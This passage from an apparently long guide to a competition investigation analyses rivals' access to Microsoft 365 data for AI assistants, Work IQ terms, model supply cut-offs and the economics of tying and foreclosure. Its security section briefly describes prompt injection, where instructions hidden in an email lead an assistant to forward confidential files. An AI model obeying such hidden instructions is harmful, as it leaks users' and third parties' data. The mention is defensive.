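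Those points are in a footnote. The provider writes that ordinary Graph access does not appear to match Copilot's in five respects: reasoning about Teams meetings, handling protected content, detecting what is open in an Office program, identifying who works with whom, and applying permissions. It concedes that outsiders can get partial access to some of these capabilities, and it gives no test results.

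In its 4 June reply to the CMA's invitation to comment, Microsoft wrote that outside firms can connect their products using "the same extensibility points and APIs that Microsoft itself uses". This could mean that Copilot uses nothing else, or only that Microsoft also uses the public APIs for some purposes. The first reading is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's sales pitch of the previous November, in which it credited Copilot's insight to "native integrations, not a patchwork of third-party connectors".

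Since June, the provider's claim about permissions has looked the weakest. Work IQ handles every request on behalf of a particular user and returns only what that user is allowed to see, whichever firm's agent makes the request. It also gives outsiders some of Microsoft's information about working relationships. Rivals' access to meeting data is less clear. Microsoft includes meetings in the data that outside applications can reason over, but not in its list of what the ten commands reach directly. A rival may therefore have to use Context or Chat, at a variable price, to match Copilot's help with meetings.

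Claude already works in a panel inside Excel, so Microsoft gives rivals at least some access to what is open on the screen, though Claude may not see everything Copilot sees. Access to protected content needs a practical test, because an outside assistant may be able to find an encrypted file but not read it.

In its reply, Microsoft also stresses its support for MCP and for Agent-to-Agent, a Google protocol that lets one agent hand a task to another. At its November 2025 conference, Microsoft announced that agents in Teams channels could use MCP to work with GitHub, Asana and Jira. In these cases, Microsoft's agent controls the task and the outside product supplies data. A rival assistant instead needs to control the task itself and draw on data in Microsoft 365. The Work IQ MCP server allows this and would have been Microsoft's best example, but Microsoft does not mention it in its reply.

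### Security and privacy

A mailbox holds salary details, medical notes, passwords and unsigned contracts, many sent by people who never agreed to let an AI company read them. An organisation that connects an outside assistant has to trust one more firm with all of it. Attackers can also hide instructions in an email. An assistant that follows them may forward confidential files to a stranger, and the more permissions it has, the more damage it can do.

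A careful customer would therefore ask for some limits on access. Work IQ checks each request against the organisation's policies, taking account of who is asking, what they want to do and what the data contains. It logs every command so that administrators can investigate afterwards. Microsoft explains that administrators can also allow or block each Work IQ server separately. The approval that TrueFoundry describes for "ask" has to come from a global administrator, the most powerful type of account, but the organisation gives it only once.

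The licence condition was different because buying Copilot for an employee does not make another firm's agent safer. Microsoft kept the logs, policies and approvals when it dropped that condition, which suggests that security never depended on the licence.

One test is whether the supplier's own assistant has to follow the same rules. Hidden instructions can fool any assistant that reads email, including Copilot, so a rule that applies only to outsiders needs a reason specific to outsiders. One possible reason is that data sent to another firm's servers leaves the area the customer's administrators control, while Copilot's requests stay inside it. That would justify stricter checks on where a rival stores data, but not a slower or less complete search.

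### What Google offers outsiders

Google has separate APIs for Gmail, Drive, Calendar, Docs and its other Workspace applications, and developers can put an add-on in the side panel of Gmail or Docs. To read the text of people's emails, an app needs what Google calls a restricted permission, and Google reviews public apps before granting it. If the app transfers emails to the developer's own servers, the developer also has to pass regular security assessments. Google's rules forbid developers from using Workspace data to train general AI models. An organisation's administrator can also approve or block each app.

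The assessment may burden a small firm, but it is a reasonable requirement for access to other people's mail. It is harder to determine whether Gemini can search a customer's mail and files in ways the public APIs do not allow. The CMA's investigation covers only Microsoft, so Google has not had to answer the provider's five points about its own suite. An investigator would have to put those points to Google and then test its answers on a Workspace account.

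### The screen and the buyer

Company A (2026), an anonymous software firm, told the CMA that control of the first screen workers turn to is often decisive in business software. It argues that assistants are becoming that screen because people use them to search, draft and schedule. *Comment on the CMA's Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026) accuses Microsoft of "deliberately unmatchable technical integration". Both submissions come from firms with an interest in the outcome, and neither includes measurements of how placement affects use.

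Microsoft's description of Copilot Chat as "the entry point into the Microsoft 365 Copilot experience" lends some support to the argument. Copilot Chat cannot search the mailbox without a paid licence, so an outside assistant connected to the mailbox can read more. If people still choose Copilot Chat, it is probably because it is in front of them and costs nothing extra.

Other companies can offer their tools inside Office as add-ins, and Microsoft counts thousands in its marketplace. The provider accepts this, but says that add-ins can't match Copilot's visibility, its default position or the ease with which administrators can roll it out. Placement also matters more for some tools than for others. A tool that helps people rewrite a sentence has to appear next to it, while an email assistant can save draft replies in the user's ordinary drafts folder without needing a button in the email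 program.

Sellers usually reach the buyer through the IT department. Company A compares the CMA's estimate of 20 to 30 million business users of Microsoft's suite with a UK workforce of about 34 million, which would be 59% to 88% of workers, or somewhat fewer if some people have two accounts. Microsoft already has a contract and a sales contact at most organisations where those people work. Company A adds that public procurement agreements suggest Microsoft's enterprise contracts typically last at least three years.

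A long contract is a serious obstacle for a rival suite. It matters less to a firm selling an assistant, because a customer can add one at any time if it has the money and its administrator approves the connection. Employees can also try an assistant first with a personal account, though many employers forbid them to put company documents into it.

Microsoft points out that 48% of the customers of Okta, which sells sign-in software, use both Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. But Okta's customers have all chosen to buy sign-in software from a firm other than Microsoft, so they are probably more willing than most companies to mix suppliers. It's also unclear from the figure whether the same employees use both suites or whether, say, a company bought a smaller one that already had Workspace.

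### Can a rival lose its model?

Model companies have cut off competitors. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes three cases, all involving Anthropic. In 2025 Anthropic withdrew Claude from Windsurf, a coding start-up, when OpenAI was about to buy it. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, but Anthropic was also promoting its own coding agent, Claude Code, to the same customers. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI, which had been comparing Claude with its own models before launching GPT-5. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through the coding tool Cursor.

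Two of these three customers were rival AI labs, and the third was about to be bought by one. None sold office software. Cursor competed directly with Claude Code and still had access to Claude when Anthropic blocked xAI. The cases show that a model company will sometimes refuse to supply a competitor, but they are weak evidence that it will refuse an ordinary seller of email assistants.

The contracts differ too. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models to build "a competing product or service", which could cover an assistant that competes with Claude Cowork. The terms that Brookings quotes from Google and OpenAI forbid only developing competing models. Under that wording, a firm could build an email assistant on Gemini even though Google sells one. Brookings treats all three policies as a threat to application developers, but the words it quotes from Google and OpenAI don't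 go that far.

A firm that loses access to one model can usually turn to another. Brookings notes that the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all improved at coding by similar amounts. It also cites estimates by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic had 40% of the enterprise market at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. By those estimates, the three companies together had 88% of the market, so a rival would struggle if they all refused to supply it at once.

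Even then, a rival could use a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own servers. The maker cannot withdraw a copy that a customer already has. Brookings gives the example of GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, which it describes as similar to American models at coding and much cheaper. It also quotes an investor at the venture capital firm a16z, who estimated an 80% chance that a start-up seeking the firm's money was using a Chinese open model. But some customers, especially public bodies, may refuse to let a Chinese model process their email, even on a server in their own country.

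A rival that loses access to Claude can switch to GPT, although its developers will have to test and adjust their instructions. Work context is harder to replace. If the rival loses access to a customer's Outlook mailbox, no other firm can supply that customer's mail, so the investigator should normally spend more time on access to data than on access to models.

A rival that is also a model company may depend on Microsoft for some of its computing as well as for access to mailboxes, as Anthropic does. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that Anthropic had committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, which would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

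### Rivals that grew without a suite

Coding tools offer the best evidence that a product can overcome an incumbent's distribution advantage. Microsoft owns GitHub, which 88% of respondents to a 2025 developer survey used, according to figures the provider itself cites. It also had an early coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. Yet CB Insights, cited by Brookings, estimates that GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code now have roughly equal shares, which together exceed 70% of the market. Cursor and Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, gained their shares without owning anything like GitHub.

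Programmers, however, usually keep a full copy of their code on their own computers, where any tool can read it, and they can often choose their own tools. An office worker's email and files are on Microsoft's or Google's servers, and an administrator decides what may connect to them. The coding market suggests that rivals can overcome a strong incumbent when they have access to users' work, but it is less reassuring about markets where they don't.

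General assistants have done well in business too. Anthropic leads Menlo's ranking without a suite of its own, though that ranking includes models sold to developers as well as assistants for office staff. Microsoft told the CMA that Claude was making considerable progress, mainly with businesses. The provider cites a Microsoft web page comparing Copilot with Claude Enterprise as proof that Microsoft exploits its better access, but the page is equally good evidence that customers are considering Claude.

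The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, goes further in its *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation*, arguing that any power Microsoft has in AI assistants is "clearly not substantial" because Copilot competes with Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and others. ITIF also expects AI to disrupt the office suite, and names newcomers in writing (Lex and Type.ai), spreadsheets (Quadratic and Meridian), slides (Gamma and Beautiful.ai) and email (Fyxer and Serif).

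ITIF's list is good evidence that firms can enter. Somebody with a new idea for a spreadsheet can evidently get a model and build the product. But ITIF gives no sales figures, and the firms on its list face different problems. Gamma can make a presentation from a short description without seeing anyone's mailbox, while an email assistant is useless without continued access to Outlook or Gmail.

ITIF's main argument also misses part of the concern. The provider complains that Microsoft uses its strength in office suites to gain share in assistants. A firm can do that while its assistant is still small, so Copilot's many competitors do not answer the complaint. Strong competition among suites would. ITIF says that Google Workspace has long been gaining share, while the provider cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that Microsoft 365 has 77% of online office software for enterprises.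 Both could be true, since a rival growing from a small base may still leave most organisations' mail with Microsoft.

### Separating a barrier from an inconvenience

Any firm that builds on another's software can list grievances, so the investigator has to measure how much each one matters. Copilot is unusually well suited to this because employees can choose a Claude model inside it. An investigator can compare Claude in Copilot with Claude connected to the same mailbox from outside. If both use the same version of the model, the model cannot be the cause of any difference.

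Suppose investigators put 100 real questions to each setup and check the answers. Claude in Copilot gets 80 right, Claude with Graph alone gets 60, and Claude with Work IQ gets 78. Better access would then account for about 20 correct answers, and an outsider could recover 18 of them by paying for Work IQ. The dispute would be mainly about the price of Work IQ. If Claude with Work IQ got only 62, the dispute would be about what Microsoft keeps for Copilot. Microsoft and the outsider also write different instructions for the model and search in different ways, so investigators should ask both firms to explain the failures before attributing them to access.

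The checklist applies to each thing a rival says it cannot get.

| Question | Probably an inconvenience | Probably a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Can the rival get it elsewhere? | Yes, as with most models | No, as with a customer's own mailbox |
| How much worse is the rival's product without it? | Users hardly notice in a blind test | It fails at tasks customers regard as essential |
| Does the supplier's own assistant follow the same rule? | Yes, or there is a security reason for the difference | No, and the rule does nothing for security |
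| Must the customer buy the supplier's assistant as well? | No | Yes, as with Work IQ in the spring of 2026 |
| What does access cost per user? | A small part of the rival's price | Enough to wipe out the rival's margin at normal use |
| Who has to approve it? | An administrator, once | The supplier, case by case, or an administrator for every user |
| Can the supplier withdraw it? | Only with enough notice to adapt | At any time, after customers have come to rely on it |
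| What happened to customers who tried the rival? | Most got it working, and some chose it | Many wanted it but gave up because of the connection |

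## Step 5: Work out whether shutting rivals out would pay

A supplier that controls a customer's mailbox can hinder a rival assistant, but it may lose more than it gains, because customers who like the rival's product may pay less for the suite or leave it. Economists have argued about this trade-off since the 1950s, mostly in disputes over tying, and an investigator can use their models to check whether the alleged foreclosure would make commercial sense.

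### The Chicago argument

The sceptical view grew out of Aaron Director's teaching at the University of Chicago. Whinston (1989), in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, sets it out before criticising it. Suppose only one firm sells an office suite, every customer would pay up to $20 per user for it, and several firms sell equally good assistants at their cost of $7. The suite firm now refuses to sell its suite without its own assistant, which also costs $7 to run. Customers will pay at most $27 for the two, because above that price they would be better off buying an assistant elsewhere and going without the suite. After paying for the assistant, the firm keeps $20 per user, the same as it made by selling the suite alone. There is only one monopoly profit, and the firm could already collect it through the price of the suite.

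The judge and scholar Richard Posner made the same point about products that people use together. A customer will pay $1 for a computation that needs one second of machine time and ten punch cards. If cards cost a cent each on the open market, the computer's owner can charge 90 cents for the machine time. If the owner makes customers buy its cards at ten cents each, it has to give the machine time away.

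On this view, a suite supplier that ties in an assistant must have some other reason, such as saving costs or charging keen customers more. But the argument assumes that rivals have no large fixed costs, so losing customers cannot drive them out. It also assumes that competition has already pushed the price of assistants down to cost, and that the suite monopoly is safe whatever happens in the market for assistants. Each of the main replies drops one of these assumptions.

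### Whinston: rivals with fixed costs

Whinston assumes the rival has fixed costs, such as development, that it has to pay however little it sells. Suppose every customer values the suite at $12 and an assistant at $15. Per user, the suite costs $2 to supply, the supplier's assistant costs $8, and the rival's assistant costs $6.

If the supplier sells the two separately, it earns $10 per user on the suite. The rival sells its assistant to everyone for just under $8, which leaves almost $2 per user towards its fixed costs. If the supplier sells only the bundle, a customer who chooses the rival's assistant has to give up the suite. Each lost sale then also costs the supplier its suite profit, so it competes harder for every customer. It can win them all by charging just under $18 for the bundle, even if the rival cuts its price to $6. With no sales, the rival cannot cover its fixed costs and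 closes. The supplier can then charge $27 for the bundle and earn $17 per user.

While the rival remains in the market, however, the supplier earns only about $8 from the bundle, compared with $10 from separate sales. The rival knows this and may wait for the supplier to give up. In this version, the tie works only if the supplier commits to it, for instance by designing the products so that it cannot easily separate them. A price list is a weak commitment, since Google could bring back a Workspace plan without Gemini fairly quickly, and Microsoft's Classic plan shows that the company can sell the household suite without Copilot.

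Whinston also shows that tying can be profitable straight away, without commitment, if customers differ in how much they value the suite. A tie also becomes more attractive if the rival has to meet a financial target to stay in business, because a bad year could force it to close. This applies to a start-up that must show growth to raise more money from investors, but less to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both earn large sums outside office software.

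Even when rivals have fixed costs, the Chicago argument holds if nobody can use an assistant without the suite and each user needs one of each. A better assistant then makes the suite more valuable, and the supplier can raise the suite's price to share the gain, so it wants good rivals to stay. A tool that only tidies an Outlook calendar comes close to this case, but ChatGPT and Claude don't, because people also use them for programming and research. Whinston finds that tying can be profitable when the second product has other uses, or when customers have an inferior alternative to the monopolist's main product.

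### Carlton and Waldman: protecting the original monopoly

In Whinston's basic model, the suite monopoly is secure. Carlton and Waldman's *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power* (2002) examines a rival that starts with the add-on and may later compete with the main product. The supplier then aims to keep its existing monopoly.

Suppose a newcomer needs $60 million to develop an assistant and $100 million to develop a suite. It expects to earn $50 million from the assistant while it builds the suite, then $130 million from the two together. Its income of $180 million would exceed its costs of $160 million, so it goes ahead. But if the incumbent ties its own assistant to its suite and the newcomer loses those early sales, the newcomer's expected income falls to $130 million. That doesn't cover its costs, so it never starts, and the incumbent keeps its suite monopoly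 even if its own assistant makes no money.

The 2002 paper also covers network effects, which make a product more useful as more people adopt it. In that version the rival lacks users rather than money, which is closer to the position of OpenAI and Anthropic. If either company lost office customers, it could still pay its developers, but it might not become the place where an organisation's staff and suppliers work together.

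A firm can sometimes get the same result through prices alone, by cutting the price of the add-on towards zero and charging more for the main product. *How Economics Can Improve Antitrust Doctrine towards Tie-In Sales* (Carlton and Waldman, 2005) calls this a "virtual tie". Copilot Chat, which costs nothing extra, fits the first half of this pattern. An investigator would also need evidence that Microsoft charges more for the suite because of Copilot Chat.

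The 2005 article adds a case in which the suite is essential but tying is still profitable, because switching assistants later is costly for customers. The supplier that signs them up first collects the profit from later versions, so the suite supplier wants to be first. But this motive disappears if the suite supplier can charge customers extra for using a rival's assistant. Microsoft's fees for using Work IQ through another firm's agent (Step 4) are such a charge. They raise a rival's costs, but they also give Microsoft a reason to let the rival stay.

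### Nalebuff: a bundle as a barrier to entry

*Bundling as an Entry Barrier* (Nalebuff, 2004) models an incumbent with market power in two products, here the suite and the assistant, and an entrant that has only one. Suppose customers' values for each product are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a customer's value for one is independent of their value for the other. Serving an extra user costs nothing.

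If the incumbent sells the products separately, its best price for each is 0.5. Half the customers buy each product, so it earns 0.25 on each and 0.5 in total. If it sells only a bundle at a price of 1, half the customers value the two products at a combined 1 or more and buy it, so profit is again 0.5.

An entrant now arrives with an identical assistant. Against separate prices it charges just under one half, takes all the assistant customers and earns about 0.25. Against the bundle, suppose it charges *p*. A customer who wants an assistant can buy the entrant's, or pay 1 − *p* more for the bundle and get the suite as well. The entrant therefore wins customers who value an assistant at more than *p* and the suite at less than 1 − *p*. Each condition holds for a share 1 − *p* of customers, which gives:

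entrant's profit = *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*)

The entrant's profit is greatest when *p* is one third. Four-ninths of customers then buy from the entrant, and it earns 4/27, or about 0.148. Bundling has cut the entrant's profit by 41% without costing the incumbent anything before entry. If setting up costs 0.2, the entrant will enter against separate prices but not against the bundle.

The incumbent can do better still by charging about 0.82 for the bundle, which earns it 0.54 before entry and limits the entrant to at most 0.11. This extra profit comes from charging different customers more effectively, and Nalebuff considers it a small part of the reason to bundle.

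The example assumes that the incumbent keeps its prices unchanged after entry. If the incumbent sold its assistant separately and would match every price cut, an entrant with an identical product would expect to earn almost nothing and might stay out even without a bundle. Nalebuff argues that bundling lets the incumbent defend both products without setting a low price for each.

The assumption of market power in both products is doubtful for today's AI assistants, since Copilot and Gemini face strong competitors. The older parts of the suite fit it better. *Competing Against Bundles* (Nalebuff, 2000) finds that a bundle's advantage over rivals grows with the number of items in it, and offers this as one factor in Microsoft Office's victory over established rivals in each component. A firm that sells only a spreadsheet or an email program faces this disadvantage whether or not the suite includes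 AI.

### What changes when each AI user costs money

Ordinary software comes close to Nalebuff's assumption of zero cost per user, but AI does not. Suppose the assistant costs both the incumbent and the entrant 0.4 per user to run, and everyone who buys the bundle uses the assistant. The best separate price for the assistant then rises to 0.7. The table keeps the bundle's price at 1 and assumes the incumbent does not change its prices after entry.

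| Profit | No running cost | Running cost of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent before entry, separate prices | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Incumbent before entry, bundle | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Entrant against separate prices | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Entrant against the bundle | 0.148 | 0.032 |
| Incumbent after entry, separate prices | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Incumbent after entry, bundle | 0.278 | 0.252 |

The bundle now takes away 64% of the entrant's profit, up from 41%. But it also lowers the incumbent's profit before entry from 0.34 to 0.30, because the incumbent provides the assistant to people who value it at less than it costs to run. Adjusting the bundle's price barely helps. In this example, once the running cost passes about 0.23, bundling lowers the incumbent's profit unless it keeps an entrant out. If it does, bundling is worthwhile, because the incumbent earns 0.30 instead of the 0.25 it would earn after entry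 with separate prices.

An investigator can look at what the AI costs to run and how many subscribers value it. If it is cheap to run, a supplier may bundle it for ordinary commercial reasons, with harm to rivals as a side effect. If it is expensive and many subscribers don't value it, the supplier needs another explanation for bundling it, and keeping rivals out is one possibility.

The answer can change as costs change. Korinek and Vipra reported in November 2024 that OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. A similar fall would reduce the 0.4 in the example to about 0.03, which is close to Nalebuff's original case. Agents, however, raise costs because they make many more calls. Including people who don't value an assistant may add little cost, since they tend not to use it. The supplier's usage records would show how much they add.

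### The calculation for withholding access

Bundling works through prices, but a supplier can also cut off a rival's assistant from the customer's data or give it worse access. In *Analyzing Vertical Mergers*, Zenger (2020), an economist at the European Commission, describes how the Commission assesses similar conduct when a supplier merges with one of its customers. The Commission asks whether the merged firm could shut rivals out, whether it would want to, and whether competition would suffer. Step 4 covered the first question. For the second, Zenger describes a simple calculation called vertical arithmetic, which compares the profit the firm makes on customers who switch to its own product with the profit it loses by not supplying the rival.

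The number of customers who switch matters as much as the profit on each one. The diversion ratio is the share of a product's lost sales that goes to a particular alternative. Pittman (2021) explains in *Three Economist's Tools for Antitrust and Merger Analysis* that when two competitors merge, raising one product's price is more attractive if the merged firm recaptures many of the lost customers through its other product.

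For an office suite the sum is:

monthly gain = (users who switch × profit on the AI) − (users who leave × profit on the suite) − lost access charges

Suppose 1,000 people use a suite with a rival's assistant. Each month, the supplier earns $15 from each suite user and $2 for each rival user's access to the data, and it would earn $10 from each user of its own assistant. If it cuts the rival off completely, 300 users switch to its assistant, 50 leave the suite and 650 keep the suite without either assistant. The supplier could instead make the rival's searches slower and less complete, so that fewer people react and most keep paying for access.

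| Monthly effect on the supplier | Full cut-off | Worse access |
|---|---|---|
| Users who switch to its assistant | 300 | 150 |
| Profit on those users | +$3,000 | +$1,500 |
| Users who leave the suite | 50 | 10 |
| Suite profit lost | −$750 | −$150 |
| Access charges lost | −$2,000 | −$320 |
| Net gain | +$250 | +$1,030 |

A full cut-off breaks even when 67 of the 1,000 users leave the suite. It would also become unprofitable if the 950 who stay negotiated a discount of 50 cents each because the suite was less useful to them. The discounts would cost $475 and turn the $250 gain into a $225 loss. The Chicago argument predicts this kind of reaction.

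In this example, giving rivals worse access (partial foreclosure) earns four times as much as cutting them off completely. Zenger criticizes vertical arithmetic for testing only a complete refusal to supply, even though partial foreclosure is usually more profitable, and for treating prices as fixed. He therefore considers it useful for a first estimate and for dismissing weak cases, but not as proof.

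By the same calculation, withholding a model is a poor strategy. If Google stopped selling Gemini to a rival email assistant, the rival could switch to another model (Step 4), so Google would lose the rival's business and gain few users. The result would be different only if Gemini could do something essential that other models could not.

### Applying the models to Microsoft and Google

Microsoft and Google have quite different incentives because they charge for AI differently. A business user who drops a rival's assistant for the paid Copilot brings Microsoft new revenue. At the January 2025 list price of $30, Microsoft keeps almost $23 a month after model costs, even for a heavy user (Step 3). With that figure in place of the example's $10, a full cut-off is profitable until about 327 of the 1,000 users leave the suite. The $23 overstates profit because it excludes discounts, development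 and sales staff. But few organisations change suites, so Microsoft could have a strong incentive to withhold access even if its profit per user is much lower.

A Workspace customer already pays for Gemini. When one of its employees switches from a rival's assistant to Gemini, Google collects nothing extra and has more requests to process. Suppose those requests cost Google $2 a month for each user who switches, and Google earns nothing from access charges. With the same numbers of users switching and leaving, Google would lose $1,350 a month by cutting the rival off. It would need a longer-term reason to do so, such as keeping the customer from leaving Workspace later.

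Pricing out the firms that sell only an assistant looks unprofitable for Google too. Even if several small ones closed, Google could not raise its prices much while customers could still choose Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic. Zenger's condition about harm supports this, because rivals that do not depend on the supplier can sustain competition. The danger is greater for a narrow product, such as an email assistant, if the large firms' general assistants are poor substitutes.

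Microsoft's behaviour does not fully fit this simple calculation. In June 2026 it stopped requiring a Copilot licence for Work IQ, even though the requirement had pushed users of rival agents towards Copilot. It may have expected to earn more from access charges, or customers may have demanded the change. The CMA had also opened its investigation less than three weeks before the announcement. Microsoft's forecasts for the old and new terms would help to distinguish between these explanations.

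Low use of Copilot would not prove that including it is harmless. *Why Tie A Product Consumers Do Not Use?* (Carlton, Gans and Waldman, 2007) shows that a tie can raise a monopolist's profit even if customers keep using the rival's product. Suppose a customer values a rival's assistant at $15 and the supplier's at $10. Once the subscription includes the supplier's assistant, the rival can charge at most $5 for its better one. The supplier can then try to collect some of the other $10 through the suite's price.

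All of these arguments apply only if the supplier has real power over the suite. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, doubts that such power lasts in digital markets, and includes Office among his examples of leaders that lost ground. He cites a 2022 survey that put Microsoft at 48% of the worldwide market for office software and Google at 46%. Gartner's much higher estimate for Microsoft (Step 4) covered only enterprises. Google's free programs give a student or a small firm a real alternative, while a bank with 20 years of spreadsheets more closely resembles the customer in the monopoly models. An investigator should therefore run the calculation separately for each kind of customer.

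### Whether agents threaten the suite

An agent that reads the mail, updates the figures and produces the finished report gives its user less reason to open Word or Excel. The organisation would still need file storage and a format its clients can read, but it might accept a cheaper suite. If so, the supplier would worry more about losing suite customers than about the profit on its own assistant.

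The possible loss is large compared with the other amounts in the example, because the 950 users who stay with the suite bring in $14,250 a month. Cutting off a rival, which would lose Google $1,350, would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of later losing those users by about 9.5 percentage points, assuming that both losses would last equally long. Microsoft may gain from a cut-off straight away, so the defensive motive would be an additional reason for it to cut off a rival.

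Some agents, however, make the suite more valuable. Claude's panel in Excel makes Excel more useful and needs an Excel subscription, so by the Chicago argument Microsoft should welcome it. The threat comes from agents that create and edit files without opening Microsoft's programs, and from those that work equally well with another firm's suite. Anthropic sells both kinds of agent, those that help the suite and those that threaten it, so Microsoft may have reason to help one Anthropic product and obstruct another.

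Carlton and Waldman also describe how a monopolist in a fast-changing industry can use its control of an add-on to monopolize whatever replaces its main product. Here the suite is the main product, the assistant is the add-on, and an agent that does most office work could be the replacement. Microsoft would then want to lead in agents even if it expected the suite to decline.

Researchers disagree about how likely such a replacement is. Barnett points to Nokia, BlackBerry and Palm, which led their markets until the iPhone and Android phones arrived. Stucke and Ezrachi challenge this kind of optimism, arguing that today's largest technology companies control several connected markets and can encourage innovations that support their business while suppressing those that threaten it. There is some evidence for each view in office software. Rival agents have arrived quickly, but they still mostly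 work on files and mail that Microsoft or Google holds.

Defending the suite seems to be the stronger motive for Google, because Google earns so little directly from moving a user to Gemini. The two motives are harder to rank for Microsoft without the company's own figures. The Teams case (Step 7) also involved a defensive motive.

### Rivals that are also customers

Microsoft sells computing capacity to OpenAI and Anthropic and owns shares in both, so it earns something when their products do well. Suppose each user of a rival's assistant brings Microsoft $3 a month in cloud profit. A full cut-off takes the assistant away from the 950 users who stay with the suite, so Microsoft loses $2,850 in cloud profit and the $250 gain becomes a loss of $2,600.

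Whether Microsoft would suffer that loss depends on the contract. If Anthropic must pay for all the capacity it has committed to buy (Step 4), even if it doesn't use it, losing some Claude users would not reduce Microsoft's cloud income until the commitment ran out. Microsoft has a stronger reason to keep a customer in business if that customer pays only for what it uses. Barnett adds that AI developers usually deal with several cloud companies, so a rival that Microsoft treated badly could take future business elsewhere.

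Not every rival has this protection. A small email assistant that runs on Amazon's servers brings Microsoft no cloud profit. Microsoft could therefore have good reason to accommodate the largest AI laboratories but much less reason to accommodate the start-ups that compete with them.

A firm that profits from a rival's sales has less reason to take them away, so competition can also weaken without anyone being shut out. Kadner-Graziano (2024) calls this the "stakeholder effect" in *Vertical mergers without foreclosure*. Microsoft might then charge more for Copilot because it also earns money when some customers choose ChatGPT instead. Finding that Microsoft wants OpenAI to survive would resolve the concern about foreclosure, but an investigator would still have to examine how hard the two compete.

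### Evidence that would identify the motive

The most useful document is the business case the supplier wrote before it added the AI or changed the access terms. If the plan makes money with every rival still competing, the supplier did not need to exclude anyone to profit. A plan that makes money only after rivals lose customers or close is much more troubling, particularly if it forecasts a later price rise. A defensive motive would appear in forecasts of suite renewals, such as when managers accepted losses on the assistant because they expected customers who used outside agents to drop the suite.

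Investigators also need to know how many customers would switch or leave. Zenger gives the example of *Telia/Bonnier Broadcasting*, a 2019 merger between a telecoms company and a broadcaster. The Commission used the companies' estimates of how many viewers would change provider if their channels became unavailable, and examined what happened when Telia made some premium content exclusive. Investigators could similarly compare rivals' sales and Copilot's sales before and after Microsoft changed Copilot Chat in April 2026 (Step 3) and Work IQ in June. This would show how strongly customers respond, though investigators would have to allow for new models released at the same time.

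Which rivals a supplier restricts is also evidence of its motive. A supplier worried about security should apply similar rules to every firm that handles similar data. If it gives good access to a slide-making tool but poor access to an agent that could replace the suite, and both handle the same files, security is an unlikely explanation. The CMA can still ask Microsoft for records of such decisions, because its timetable allows further formal requests for information in November and December 2026.

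Emails about "winning" or "protecting Office" don't necessarily show wrongdoing. Any firm facing a new competitor wants to keep its customers, and building a better assistant is a legitimate way to do it. A message that Microsoft must improve Copilot or lose Office users shows a defensive motive but no wrongdoing. A message proposing to keep meeting data from outside agents because they might replace Office is far stronger evidence, since it connects that motive to a restriction that doesn't benefit users.

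Motive is also only part of a case. The CMA is asking whether Microsoft's practices reduce competition, which they could do even if Microsoft didn't intend it. The Next Web's *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft* reports that the CMA is also looking at whether Copilot's defaults in Office and Teams shut out other AI tools.

Economists disagree about what to do when the evidence is mixed. Carlton and Waldman think courts and economists cannot reliably measure the harms and benefits of tying, so they recommend great caution about intervening, even where harm is theoretically possible. Zenger argues that when rivals depend heavily on one supplier, an authority should demand stronger evidence before dismissing a concern, because a mistake would do more damage. In an office software case, caution makes sense for a cheap bundle that rivals can answer with a better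 product, but Zenger's standard is more appropriate for access to a customer's own mail, which a rival cannot get from anyone else.

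## Step 6: Measure what users gain

A supplier that defends its AI as an improvement should have to prove the improvement, just as a rival has to prove the harm. In its June reply to the CMA, Microsoft called adding features to existing products "the mechanism by which markets deliver value". It counted more than 1,100 new features in a year across Microsoft 365, Copilot, SharePoint and its security products. But a supplier can add many features that few people use. An investigator needs to know whether users pay less or get more done, and whether they would have gained as much if another firm had supplied the AI.

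### When joining two stages lowers the price

Vertical integration can lower prices by removing a double markup, as in the earlier example of the email firm. How much prices fall depends on what an independent model maker could charge.

Suppose buyers take Q subscriptions to an AI assistant when the price is P = 12 − Q, and running the model costs 2 per subscription. A firm that owns both the model and the application earns 10 − Q per subscription, or (10 − Q) × Q in total. Its profit is highest when Q is 5 and the price is 7.

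Now suppose one monopolist owns the model and another owns the application. If the model maker charges *w* per subscription, the application firm earns (12 − *w* − Q) × Q and does best by selling (12 − *w*) ÷ 2. The model maker therefore earns (*w* − 2) × (12 − *w*) ÷ 2, which is greatest when *w* is 7. The application firm adds its own margin, charges 9.5 and sells only 2.5.

| Arrangement | Charge for the model | Price to users | Sales | Combined profit | Users' gain |
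|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | Cost of 2 | 7 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Two monopolists | 7 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 18.75 | 3.13 |
| Competing model makers | 3 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 24.75 | 10.13 |
| Two firms with a fixed-fee contract | 2, plus a lump sum | 7 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 |

Users' gain is the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay. This gain quadruples when one owner replaces two monopolists, so the case for integration can be strong.

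In this example, though, the price to users is always 6 + *w*/2, so integration lowers it by half the model maker's margin. If competition among model makers has already pushed *w* down to 3, the price falls by 0.5 instead of 2.5. A contract can remove the whole problem without a merger. If the model maker charges 2 per subscription plus a fixed fee of 15, the application firm has the same reason as a single owner to charge 7. The model maker then earns 15 instead of 12.5, and the application firm keeps 10 instead of 6.25.

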